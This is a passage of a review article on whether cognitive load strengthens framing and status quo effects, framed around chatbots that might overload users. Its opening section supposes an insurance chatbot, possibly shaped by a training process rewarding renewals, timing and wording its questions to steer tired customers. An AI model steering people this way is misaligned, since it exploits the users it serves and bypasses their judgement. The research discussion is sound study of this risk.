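# Cognitive load and susceptibility to AI persuasion and manipulation

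## The worry about overloaded users, and what cognitive load means

Cognitive load is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited working memory and attention at a given moment. Psychologists and economists have long studied how it changes people's decisions, often by having volunteers remember a number while they choose. This research has practical relevance to conversational AI because a chatbot can occupy a person's mind and then ask them to make a choice in the same conversation.

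Suppose a customer spends forty minutes renewing home insurance through a chatbot. They estimate the rebuilding cost of the house, list their valuables, find old claims, and weigh three levels of excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) against three premiums, which appear one at a time. The chatbot then asks, "Shall I keep your current plan?" Saying yes ends the chat, while saying no leads to more questions. The customer says yes. The plan may suit them well, but they might have chosen differently if the chatbot had asked in the first minute, or if it had asked, "Which of these plans would you like?"

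The worry is that companies could arrange such moments on purpose, or that such moments could arise without anybody planning them. It rests on five premises:

1. A conversation can load, distract or tire the person taking part in it.
2. People in that state are swayed more by frames and defaults. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently, and a default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing.
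3. The system can present a frame or a default at that moment.
4. The effect survives outside the laboratory.
5. A developer, a client or a training process has reason to use it.

The evidence for these is very uneven. Few people would dispute that a chatbot can present a default. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, consider it trivial to word a chatbot's messages so that they exploit a bias, and add that other wording could weaken the bias. Their everyday example doesn't involve a chatbot. The payment app Square makes customers actively select "no tipping", and tips have gone up. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot described a choice between jobs at two colleges. Presenting one college as the current state of affairs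 raised its share from 53% to 70%, an effect known as status quo bias. A scenario about investments showed no significant effect.

Those participants were under no added load, so a default can work on a customer who isn't overloaded. The disputed part of the worry is that overloaded customers are even easier to steer.

Chatbots may not increase users' cognitive load. Many people use them to save effort, and Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, cite two studies in which chatbots reduced users' load. The effect depends largely on how the dialogue is designed. An insurer that earns money from renewals has an obvious motive to overload customers, and a training process that rewards renewals could favour whatever timing and wording produce them, even if nobody decided to tire customers. Pilli and Nallur warn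 of malicious use if systems can infer from earlier dialogue who is susceptible. Whether such use would work is a separate question from whether it would be manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or impairs a person's judgement.

### Working memory and the kinds of load

Working memory is the small store of information a person holds and manipulates while thinking. New contents last some 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. The psychologist George Miller estimated the store's capacity at seven items, give or take two. Nelson Cowan later lowered this to about four, and his paper *The Magical Mystery Four* puts it at three to five meaningful items for young adults. The insurance customer comparing three excesses with three premiums already has six numbers to keep track of.

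What counts as one item depends on what the person knows. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, stress that the narrow limits apply to new information and effectively vanish for material already organised in long-term memory. A fluent reader takes in "characteristics" as a single element, while someone learning to read English has to work through a row of squiggles. An insurance broker would recognise a standard package where the customer sees an excess, a cover limit and a list of exclusions that all affect one another. The same chat loads them differently, so nobody can work out the load from the transcript alone.

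John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to guide teaching, and its categories are now the usual terms for discussing cognitive load. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, meaning how many interacting elements a particular person has to consider together. Extraneous load comes from how someone presents the material and what the procedure makes people do. The definition of germane load has changed. In 1998, Sweller and colleagues defined it as a separate load, devoted to learning, that replaced the extraneous load removed by better teaching. Total load should therefore have stayed the same when teaching improved, but numerous experiments found that it fell. Sweller and colleagues now use the term for the working memory resources that a person devotes to the intrinsic part of the task. Slava Kalyuga, whom *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive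 Load Theory* quotes, went further and argued that the older concept may be redundant, since intrinsic and extraneous load already account for what it describes.

Extraneous load matters most for the worry about AI, because a designer can raise it without changing the decision itself. A chatbot that gives nine prices in nine messages, instead of one small table, makes the same plans harder to compare. A voice assistant could make comparing them harder still, because listeners have to remember what was said, whereas readers of a text chat can scroll back.

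Cognitive load theory has a limit here because its founders wanted to explain how much pupils learn. A finding that overloaded pupils learn less algebra does not show whether an overloaded customer will accept a default option.

### What is easily confused with load

Time pressure is the condition most similar to cognitive load. One model of working memory links the two in a formula, load = *aN/T*, where *a* is how long each mental operation occupies attention, *N* is the number of operations and *T* is the total time available. Ten operations of one second each produce a load of 0.5 if the person has 20 seconds, and 0.8 if they have 12.5. A deadline therefore raises load in this sense, but it also leaves people less time to read the question and find the right button. *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making* (Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta, 2017) included questions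 that hardly anyone should get wrong, such as multiplying by zero, or choosing between a sure sum and a gamble whose worst outcome paid more than that sum. Time pressure increased errors on these questions. A result obtained under time pressure may therefore reflect careless clicking as much as a stronger bias.

Fatigue builds up over time and outlasts the task that caused it, while load in the strict sense lasts only as long as something occupies working memory. The two may be connected. Sweller and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Chen and colleagues in which students who practised mathematics without breaks had less working memory capacity afterward than students who spaced their practice. Related research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, has produced conflicting meta-analyses. After forty minutes, the insurance customer might be tired, under heavy load,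 or both, and the remedies only partly overlap. A clearer table would lower the load, but a tired customer needs a break.

Distraction draws attention elsewhere, for instance to a message arriving on the phone. It can add to load, but it can also make a person miss a sentence entirely, so its wording can't sway them. Information overload comes from the choice itself, as when an insurer offers forty plans. It changes what the person knows about the options, whereas holding a number in memory leaves the description of the options unchanged.

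People who could think harder but don't bother may give the same answers as people who have no capacity left. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying for performance. Deck and colleagues, for example, made correct recall of a memorised number worth $35. The problem remains with a real chatbot, because a customer who says yes to the current plan may be uninterested in insurance rather than overloaded.

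### How researchers impose load and measure it

The usual method is the dual-task experiment, in which people make decisions while doing a second task. Deck and colleagues gave participants six seconds to memorise an eight-digit number, then 21 seconds to make a decision, then ten seconds to type the number back. The same people also did other treatments, in random order. In one, they memorised a pattern of dots in a four-by-four grid. In another, they heard a letter every three seconds and pressed a button whenever it matched the one three letters earlier.

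The methods differed in strength. Memorising numbers and the listening task had effects of similar size. Both worsened performance on mathematics and logic problems and made people more averse to risk, but neither had a discernible effect on how people divided money with a stranger. The dot task changed behaviour in the same direction, but only modestly. Memorising digits has a drawback when the decision also involves numbers, because the two tasks may interfere with each other for reasons that have little to do with general capacity. Some researchers use strings of letters instead.

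A conversation can also include the second task. In Pilli and Nallur's 2026 experiment, a chatbot asked some participants easy yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare performing artists described by reference to earlier ones. The first artist gives three shows at 2,000 units each and has four stars, the second gives twice as many shows on the same terms, the third gives as many as the second for half the first one's pay, and so on. The fourth artist works out to have six shows, 1,000 units per show and two stars. The chatbot then told these participants to remember the fourth artist's details for later and moved on to an unrelated choice. That instruction makes the task similar to digit memorising, since the details compete for working memory while the person chooses. Chatbots seldom give such an instruction in ordinary conversations, but a customer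 trying to remember an earlier quotation is in much the same position.

Researchers also need to check that participants were actually under load. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed at NASA's Ames Research Center and widely used with pilots. In the common short version, described in *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. The scores make sense only in comparison. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* covers 19 articles on a set of cockpit-like tasks and reports mean scores of 25.3 for the easy versions and 62.8 for the hard ones. But scores ranged from 10 to 56 on the easy versions and from 45 to 77 on the hard ones, so a score of 50 could have come from either.

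Self-reports have known weaknesses. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* points out that people differ in what they consider difficult, and Sweller and colleagues note that a single rating at the end is higher than the average of several ratings taken along the way. Many experiments therefore add a behavioural measure, but these are also ambiguous. People who fail to recall the item they were asked to memorise may have been under heavy load or may have ignored the item, and slow responses can reflect either strain or care.

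Pilli and Nallur used all three kinds of measure. Their complex chat raised reported mental demand by a large amount, about 0.85 to 1.08 standard deviations, and lengthened response times by 0.59 in the status quo part of the study. Recall was better after the complex chat, and people who recalled more reported slightly more mental demand, most likely because they had put in more effort and noticed it. The correlations were small, at 0.13 and 0.105, so the measures are poor substitutes for one another. Pilli and Nallur also concede that a complex dialogue may cause boredom, fatigue or distraction that the questionnaire does not pick up.

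### Why load should matter, in theory

Most researchers who expect load to strengthen biases reason from dual-process theory. The classic version of the theory divides thinking into System 1, which is intuitive, fast and takes little effort, and System 2, which is deliberate, slow and draws on working memory. Holding a number in mind uses up some working memory, so people are more likely to decide by intuition. If frames and defaults act on intuition, and deliberation would normally correct their effects, then a person under load should show a larger bias.

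That argument depends on several hypotheses, and any of them could be wrong. People who would not have deliberated anyway lose nothing when load takes away their capacity to do so. Consistent with this, Deck and colleagues found that load had the most effect on people who scored highly on a test of overriding a tempting wrong answer. Deliberation may also merely supply reasons for a first impression instead of correcting it. Finally, taking in a frame requires some attention to the words, so a heavy enough load could weaken the frame's effect.

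Theorists disagree about intuition as well. *The Dual Process model* (Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues, 2025) compares the classic account with a revised one, "Dual Process Model 2.0", in which some intuitions are themselves logical, so a person who relies on intuition may still give the sound answer. Participants judged whether someone had intentionally caused a side effect that the person foresaw but did not aim at. Load made participants less likely to call good side effects intentional, and "not intentional" is also the logical answer on that task. Participants took longer to judge good side effects than bad ones, which Zucchelli and colleagues read as a sign that people were still deliberating. The researchers doubted that a second task alone would use up all of a person's capacity, and they added a deadline in their other experiment.

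All this is a reason to define cognitive load as a demand on working memory and attention, without including a prediction about its effects. Researchers can then impose load, check that they have done so, and test whether it changes people's choices. If the term instead meant the state in which intuition takes over, no experiment could find that load leaves a bias unchanged.

### Telling a stronger bias from a general shift

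Answering that question takes a comparison of four groups. The bias is the difference in choice between two presentations of the same options. Moderation by load is that difference under high load minus the same difference under low load:

bias = share choosing the option under presentation A − share choosing it under presentation B

moderation = bias under high load − bias under low load

Suppose people choose between a sure option and a gamble, and the experimenter describes the outcomes either as gains or as losses. Without load, 60% take the sure option under the gain wording and 45% under the loss wording. With load, the figures are 65% and 50%. The last row of the table gives other results that load might have produced.

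| | Gain wording | Loss wording | Bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 52.5% |
| Load, as in the example | 65% | 50% | 15 points | 57.5% |
| Load, different outcome | 65% | 40% | 25 points | 52.5% |

In the example, load made people more likely to choose the sure option regardless of wording, but the bias stayed at 15 points, so moderation is zero. In the last row, the average stays the same while the effect of wording grows by ten points. Only that pattern would support the premise that frames sway people more when they are under load.

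The distinction matters for reading older research. Deck and colleagues found that load made people more risk-averse overall. If this effect were the same under both wordings, it would produce the middle row of the table, and a chatbot would gain no extra power from its choice of words. Researchers cannot distinguish the two patterns if they test only one wording.

A difference of 15 percentage points matters more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Many papers therefore report Cohen's *h*, which gives more weight to differences near the ends of the scale (*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares). In the example, *h* is 0.30 both with and without load, so the conclusion does not change.

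Researchers often find a statistically significant bias under load, fail to find one without load, and wrongly conclude that load made the difference. With 100 people in each group and choices near 50%, the margin of error on a single bias is about 14 points. A bias of 15 points under load would therefore be statistically significant and a bias of 12 without load would not. But the two differ by only three points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 20. Estimating how much load changes a bias as precisely as the bias itself takes four times as many participants, because it requires twice as many groups and twice as many people in each. An experiment large enough to detect a framing effect can therefore be too small to show whether load changed it.

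## Does cognitive load strengthen framing effects?

Few experiments have varied both the wording of a choice and the cognitive load on the person making it. Two that did came from the same group at Washington State University. In the first, load made people gamble less but did not enlarge the framing effect. In the second, the framing effect was about ten percentage points larger under load. The rest of the evidence is less direct because it concerns people with small working memories, people in a hurry, or biases other than framing.

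### Risky choices, attributes and goals

The standard example of framing comes from a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. Some read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people would die under programme A, while programme B had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

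The numbers are the same in both versions, and each programme saves 200 people on average. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain option, while 78% of the second group chose the gamble (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2022, *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*). Only 22% of the second group therefore chose the certain option, a framing effect of 50 percentage points.

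Tversky and Kahneman explained this effect, called risky-choice framing, with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Describing the outcomes as lives saved sets the reference point at nobody saved, so saving 200 people for certain feels worth more than a one-third chance of saving 600. Describing them as deaths sets it at nobody dead, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600.

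Attribute framing describes a single property of something. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) had consumers rate ground beef labeled "75% lean" or "25% fat". Consumers rated the "75% lean" beef higher, but the gap narrowed once they had tasted the meat. Goal framing describes the consequences of acting or not acting. A clinic can tell patients that a test gives them a chance to catch a disease early, or that they lose that chance if they skip the test.

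An insurance chatbot could use all three kinds of framing. It could describe a higher premium as a certain loss or as protection already gained, say that the company pays 95% of claims or that it refuses 5%, and invite the customer to keep their cover or to avoid losing it. The experiments on load and framing described below all used risky choices, so they are weak evidence about the other two kinds.

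Researchers also disagree about how far framing effects are mistakes. David Mandel has argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes programme A the better choice, and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which makes it the worse one. The usual wording of programme A also mentions only the survivors or only the dead. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-choice framing effects result partly from mismatched option descriptions*, attribute part of the effect to such omissions. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that supplying the missing information doesn't remove the effect. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, takes framing effects as a sign that human judgement is well adapted. If people are responding to a sensible reading of the words,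 deliberation has less to correct, so limiting it should have less effect on their choices.

### What rival accounts predict

If cognitive load leaves intuition uncorrected, as the dual-process account holds, it should strengthen framing effects. In Kahneman's version of the account, however, people deliberate only when something alerts them to a conflict, and someone who reads one wording of the disease problem has no reason to suspect that another exists. Bogdanov, Corbin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* that people with large and small working memories should then be equally prone to the effect. By the same logic, load should matter only when people see both wordings and have a chance to notice that they describe the same outcomes.

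Other psychologists think that intuition and deliberation run at the same time from the start. On that view, some people think of the alternative wording on their own, so load should strengthen the framing effect even among people who see only one version.

Fuzzy-trace theory offers a different explanation, that people store both the exact numbers and the gist of what they read, and decide by the simplest gist that yields a preference. In the disease problem, the exact numbers don't favour either programme, because the two are equal on average. The gist of the first wording is that A saves some people and B might save none, so A looks better. The gist of the second is that some people die under A and possibly none under B, so B looks better. In this theory, extracting the gist is a skill. Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010), in *Memory reflected in our decisions*, cite research in which young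 children, who concentrate on the numbers, showed no framing effects. Load might therefore leave the effect unchanged or even shrink it.

On a least-effort account, people under load try to reach an acceptable answer with little effort. A sure $20 is easier to evaluate than a 26% chance of $78, so they should choose the sure option more often under either wording. Load would then change choices overall without changing the size of the framing effect.

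The remaining possibility is that people holding letters in mind never take in the odds and amounts, and so have little besides the wording to rely on. If they miss the wording as well, its effect should weaken.

| Account | Expected change in the framing effect under load |
|---|---|
| Deliberation corrects intuition when something alerts it | None if people see one wording, larger if they see both |
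| Intuition and deliberation run side by side | Larger |
| Fuzzy-trace theory | None, or smaller |
| Least effort | None, but more choices of the sure option |
| Failure to take in the options | Larger if people miss the numbers, smaller if they miss the wording |

Thinking can also help produce a framing effect. According to query theory, people decide by asking themselves for reasons and give more weight to the reasons that come to mind first, and the wording influences which ones those are. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that changing the order of people's thoughts cut the framing effect from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. If much of the framing effect depends on recalling reasons, people with less mental capacity to recall them may not be easier to sway.

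### Choosing while remembering letters

Whitney, Rinehart and Hinson (2008), in *Framing effects under cognitive load*, gave participants a hypothetical sum of money and asked them to choose between a sure option and a gamble in which they would keep or lose the whole sum. The sure option was worded as either keeping part of the sum or losing part of it. On half of the trials, participants also had to remember a string of random letters while choosing.

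The usual framing effect appeared with and without the letters. Load made people gamble less and choose faster, but as Bogdanov and colleagues note, it did not enlarge the effect of the wording. Whitney and colleagues concluded that people were using a rule of thumb to reach satisfactory decisions with minimal effort. If the same held for the insurance customer, a demanding conversation might encourage a safe-looking choice but wouldn't strengthen the effect of the chatbot's wording.

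The same laboratory got a different answer eleven years later in *Working memory loads differentially influence frame-induced bias and normative choice* (Hinson, Whitney and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recruited 80 adults, analysed data from 76 and compared four groups. One group had no extra task, and another remembered five letters on every trial. The other two remembered a single word, pleasant in one group and unpleasant in the other, which took up little memory but might stir some emotion. Participants started with a hypothetical $200 and made 80 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, with ten seconds for each. On most trials one option was clearly better on average, so the researchers could measure mistakes as well as framing effects. They also tested participants' memory of the options after each choice.

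The framing effect was 10 points larger in the letter group than in the group with no extra task. The standard error was 4 points, so anything from about 2 to 18 points is plausible. The letter group also did worse in other ways:

- They took good gambles 17 points less often.
- Their answers about the options were about 10 points less accurate.
- They decided almost a second faster.

This looks more like a failure to take in the options than a failure to restrain an emotional reaction. In every group, framing effects were large on trials where people answered the question about the options incorrectly, and small where they answered it correctly. Hinson and colleagues think that people put less effort into the choice so they could remember the letters, and fell back on the bias they already had. The emotional words had no reliable effect on accuracy. In the group with pleasant words, the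 framing effect was absent at first and appeared later, while in the group with unpleasant words it started large and faded. Hinson and colleagues could not fully explain this pattern and warned that it might be due to the small sample.

The link between knowledge and framing may not be causal, because the researchers could assign people to remember letters but not to understand the options. Drifting attention on a particular trial, for example, may make a person both forget the odds and go along with the wording.

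A bigger problem is that the result may not be a framing effect. On the trials that Hinson and colleagues analysed, the sure option was a gain of $5 in one condition and a loss of $5 in the other. These outcomes differ by $10, whereas keeping $20 out of $78 and losing $58 out of $78 are the same outcome in different words. Some of the extra gambling in the loss condition could therefore be a reasonable response to a worse sure option. The experiment is good evidence that a letter load makes people learn less about their options, but weaker evidence that load makes them more sensitive to pure changes of wording.

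### People with more or less working memory

Corbin and colleagues found larger framing effects in students with more working memory, the reverse of what we might expect if a shortage of working memory strengthens framing. They measured working memory in 85 students with a task that alternates sums with letters to remember, then gave each student one version of the disease problem. The students rated their preference from 1 (definitely programme A) to 7 (definitely programme B).

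The average rating was 3.33 when the problem was framed as saving people and 4.28 when it was framed as deaths. For students well above average in working memory capacity, the statistical model's estimated ratings were 3.06 and 4.80, a large framing effect. For students well below average, they were 4.81 and 3.67, a framing effect in the opposite direction. Corbin and colleagues suggested that people with more capacity take in more of the context, including the frame. They had considered this outcome in advance, based on fuzzy-trace theory.

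The original study's link between working memory and framing didn't hold up in a larger sample. Bogdanov and colleagues, who included two of the original researchers, registered their plan before collecting data, used three memory tests instead of one, and added five more problems about human lives. They recruited 562 people online and kept 425; most of those excluded had seen such problems before. The disease problem produced a clear framing effect of 1.37 points on the seven-point scale, but the effect was practically the same size at every level of working memory. The data were between 3 and 10 times more likely if there was no association between working memory and framing than if there was one. Even if the interaction reported in the original study was real, that study had only about a 59% chance of detecting it.

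The replication also fixed a flaw in the 2010 procedure. Students had always taken the memory test first, so those who struggled with it may have been too tired to read the disease problem carefully.

A person's style of thinking predicts susceptibility to framing little better than cognitive capacity does. Mandel and Kapler (2018) write in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* that earlier studies found mostly small links between deliberate thinking and resistance to framing. Wyszynski and Diederich did find that people's attitudes to risk and styles of thinking changed the size of the effect, but each participant saw both wordings. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, participants also saw both versions of a problem in every older study that found more able people resisted framing better.

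These findings don't settle how load affects framing, because people with a small working memory have had a lifetime to find ways of coping, unlike people whose working memory is temporarily full. Corbin reported one later experiment that examined both capacity and load. Under high memory demands, people with more capacity showed a smaller framing effect than people with less. This is what we would expect if overload strengthens framing effects, although Bogdanov and colleagues describe Corbin's later findings as mixed overall.

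### Choosing in a hurry

Time pressure has produced the largest increases in framing effects. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, gave 195 students a hypothetical sum on each trial, such as $78. They then chose between a sure amount, worded as "Keep $20" or "Lose $58", and a 26% chance of keeping everything. They had one second to decide in half of the trials. Two smaller experiments used points that participants could exchange for money. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, repeated the procedure while tracking participants' eyes. The table gives the share of trials on which people gambled.

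| Experiment | Time limit | Gain wording | Loss wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 195 people | None | 40% | 59% | 19 points |
| | 1 second | 31% | 65% | 34 points |
| Guo and colleagues, 13 people | None | 54% | 66% | 13 points |
| | 1.25 seconds | 49% | 68% | 18 points |
| Guo and colleagues, 52 people | 3 seconds | 58% | 62% | 4 points |
| | 1 second | 51% | 65% | 14 points |
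| Roberts and colleagues, 45 people | None | 52% | 64% | 12 points |
| | 1 second | 34% | 64% | 30 points |

The eye-tracking data suggest that time pressure affected choices by limiting what people looked at before choosing. This is a simpler explanation than the idea that framing comes from a fast, intuitive system, which Guo and colleagues took their results to support. With a one-second limit, people chose after looking at a single spot on 54% of trials, compared with 12% with no time limit, and they rarely picked an option they hadn't looked at. The display showed gains and losses in different shades of grey, and time pressure made people look at the sure gain first even more often. Many of them chose it without ever looking at the gamble. Under the loss wording, time pressure had no effect on choices.

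So the framing effect increased at least partly because of how people searched the screen. This matters for chatbots because how people search depends on the layout. Roberts and colleagues note that time pressure has increased framing effects in studies with pictures and reduced them in studies with more text. In a 1993 experiment discussed by Guo and colleagues, Svenson and Benson gave people 40 seconds for problems that included the disease problem, and found weaker framing effects than without the limit. A customer's task when reading paragraphs in a chat window is more like that one than a one-second choice between pie charts. Another study, *Tempus Fugit*, found that time pressure left attitudes to risky gains unchanged and made people more cautious about losses, whereas a stronger framing effect would have made them take more risks with losses.

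### Does load make choices more biased in general?

Psychologists and economists often describe people under cognitive load as generally more impulsive and more biased. A 2015 experiment by the economists Cary Deck and Salar Jahedi is an influential source for that view. Participants memorised either one digit or eight, did a short task, and then typed the digits back for a possible $22. The tasks were arithmetic, choices between sure and risky sums, choices between earlier and later payments, and a test of anchoring, which is the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's estimate.

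Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, repeated the experiment at Virginia Tech with the original software and instructions, and analysed data from 198 participants. The eight-digit load again made people worse at arithmetic, by 7 points compared with 12 in the original, but its effects on decisions mostly vanished. In the original, load cut the share of risky choices by 5.4 points. In the replication, it cut it by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

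The two estimates aren't strictly incompatible, because the margin of error on the difference between them is nearly 6 points. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined drop of about 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Deck and Jahedi found the strongest effect among people whose arithmetic suffered most. When Ball and colleagues looked at the equivalent group, their data were nearly ten times more likely if load had no effect on risk-taking than if it had the original effect.

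The risk task also contains a proper test of framing, though neither team intended to use it as one. In one version, participants received $2 and chose between adding $10 for certain and taking an even chance of adding $22 or nothing. In the other, they received $24 and chose between giving up $12 for certain and taking an even chance of losing $22 or nothing. In both versions, the sure option left them with $12 and the gamble left them with $24 or $2.

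| Share choosing the gamble | One digit | Eight digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, gain wording | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| Original, loss wording | 45.7% | 43.9% |
| Replication, gain wording | 61.4% | 56.8% |
| Replication, loss wording | 44.6% | 48.3% |

People in both samples gambled more under the gain wording, the reverse of the usual framing effect. Ball and colleagues suggest that some participants may have seen even the losses as gains because they were playing with money the experimenters had just given them. When the analysis compares each person only with themselves, load changes the gap between wordings by less than half a point in the original and by under 3 points in the replication, well within the margin of error. Without that restriction, the changes are 5 and 8 points, but most of that comes from different people happening to face different problems.

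In the replication, both raw percentages moved closer to 50%. Ball and colleagues note that this is consistent with load making people more cautious about gains and bolder about losses, but careless answers would produce the same pattern. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined many studies and found that people who score lower on cognitive ability make more errors but don't have a different taste for risk. If load also increases errors without changing people's taste for risk, it could weaken framing effects. Suppose a fifth of the people in the disease problem answered at random because they were overloaded. The shares choosing the certain option would move from 72% and 22% to about 68% and 28%, and the framing effect would fall from 50 percentage points to 40.

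Load unexpectedly made the original participants more patient, as they chose the earlier payment less often, by about 4 points. Deck and Jahedi attributed this to the payments being hypothetical, and their second experiment reversed the result. Ball and colleagues found a change of less than one point.

In the anchoring task, participants picked a number between 20 and 80 and then counted the letter S in a grid of S's and 5's. When they held one digit in memory, picking a number ten higher raised their count by 0.7 in the original study and 0.9 in the replication. Holding eight digits increased this effect by 0.3 and 0.6, respectively. Both increases are in the direction expected if load strengthens anchoring, but neither is statistically significant.

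Other results are also mixed. Ball and colleagues list three studies in which load made people more averse to small risks, including the one by Whitney and colleagues, and another in which load made people bid more for lottery tickets. Dickinson studied food insecurity, which might impose cognitive load in everyday life, and did not find the effect on risky choices that he had expected.

### Consistent choices and decoys

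Drichoutis and Nayga (2017), in *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, tested whether load makes people's choices less coherent. They had 178 students in Athens remember one digit or eight while dividing points between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. Each student did this 60 times at varying exchange rates. The researchers then checked whether the choices contradicted each other. A student who chose one combination when another was available shouldn't later choose the other when the first would take fewer points. Only 2 of 50,000 simulated students who chose at random came close to full consistency, so the test was hard to pass by luck.

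Holding eight digits in memory harmed the students' performance on reasoning tasks but didn't make their choices less consistent or change their willingness to take risks. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even small differences. This counts against the idea that overloaded people choose erratically, but it doesn't show that they resist framing, because a person can choose consistently within one wording and still choose differently under another.

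A decoy is an extra option that changes how people choose among the others. An insurer might make its premium plan look good by adding a slightly worse plan at the same price, or make it look like a sensible compromise by adding an extravagant one. In *Context effects on choice under cognitive load* (2022), 96 people shopped for groceries in a simulated online store, choosing among three products by price and quality. On half of the 96 trials, they also had to remember a telephone number. They found those trials harder, but the decoys' effects on their choices were equally large with and without the number.

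If a decoy works just as well on people who aren't under cognitive load, its designer has no reason to overload them, but a clear head doesn't protect them either. However, people who found choosing under load especially hard tended to show larger decoy effects. They also took longer to respond, and the longer response times statistically accounted for the whole link between difficulty and decoy effects, which doesn't fit the idea of a snap judgement under strain.

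### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different loads. Remembering five letters was hard enough that people got more than a fifth of the recall questions wrong in the experiment by Hinson and colleagues, while remembering a single word left recall almost perfect and didn't reduce what people knew about the options. Unlike remembering letters, a one-second time limit cuts reading short.

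People also decide how to divide their effort. Students at Virginia Tech recalled 36% of the eight-digit numbers, compared with 43% in the original sample at the University of Arkansas. They may have had worse memories, or they may have cared less about the $22 and paid more attention to the decisions, in which case the load was lighter than it looked. Hinson's participants seem to have done the opposite and paid less attention to the choice. A customer talking to a chatbot usually earns nothing for remembering an earlier quotation, and can forget it or scroll back to find it. Experiments that pay well for recall may therefore overstate how much a conversation interferes with a decision.

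Experimental design also matters. In the experiments by Whitney, Guo and Roberts and their colleagues, each person repeatedly saw choices worded as gains and as losses, so they had many chances to notice that only the wording changed. Load could interfere with noticing this. A customer whom a chatbot asks once, in one wording, has no such chance, so Kahneman's account implies that load should make little difference to them. The account in which intuition and deliberation run in parallel implies that it should make a difference. An experiment in which each person makes one choice, under one wording and one level of load, would help decide between the two accounts.

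An experiment with one choice per person would have to be large, because it would lose the extra precision that a small experiment gets from repeated choices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point increase in a framing effect, with choices near 50%, researchers would need almost 800 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in all. Hinson and colleagues had about 19 in each group.

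## Does cognitive load make people keep the status quo or the default?

When 840 people chose fittings for an imaginary flat, a memory load did not make them more likely to accept the landlord's preset options. The presets strongly influenced choices with or without the load. Some theories of why people stay with what they have imply that load should matter. This result counts against those theories, but it comes from one kind of decision and a fairly mild load.

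### Bias, preference, inertia and delay

People show status quo bias when they favour an option because it is already in place, and the default effect when they favour it because they get it by doing nothing. The status quo and the default are usually the same option, as when an insurance policy renews automatically. They differ if the policy lapses at the end of the year unless the customer acts, because the status quo is then the current plan and the default is no insurance.

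Researchers don't always distinguish status quo bias from the default effect. Yam and Feldman argued that an influential 2011 experiment on defaults had measured status quo bias instead, because its participants read about a house that already had one kind of light bulb installed. Chambers (2023), in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, recommended their plan for an experiment that would vary the two separately. The plan's first version varied which bulbs were already installed and where a preference slider started. A reviewer objected that the slider measured a preference and not a choice, so presetting it wasn't much of a default.

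A customer can also keep a plan for reasons other than bias, and the insurer's records look the same whatever the reason. They may have compared the plans and liked the current one best. Switching may involve forms, a survey of the house and a gap in cover, which can make staying sensible. Or they may have decided to think about it next week, and the plan renewed in the meantime.

Experiments can separate a bias toward the current option from preference, delay and switching costs. To test for preference, researchers tell different people that different options are current. If people choose a plan because they prefer it, the same share should choose it whether or not it is the current one. To rule out delay, researchers can require a choice or count "decide later" as a separate answer. To rule out switching costs, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, used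 situations that had none or said that somebody else would pay them. In one problem, participants ran a consulting firm in either an older building or a newer, better located one, and could move to the other. The landlord there would pay for the move. People in the older building were willing to pay up to about 10% more rent for the newer one, while people already in the newer building wanted 22% off their rent before they would leave, so the better building was worth about twice as much to those who already had it.

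It's harder to tell whether one person's choice reflects status quo bias. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test, which *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* presents as a way to expose this bias. Someone who rejects a change should also consider the opposite change. A customer who thinks it would be a mistake either to raise or to lower their insurance excess may be right, but should be able to explain why the current amount is best.

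### The budget and job problems

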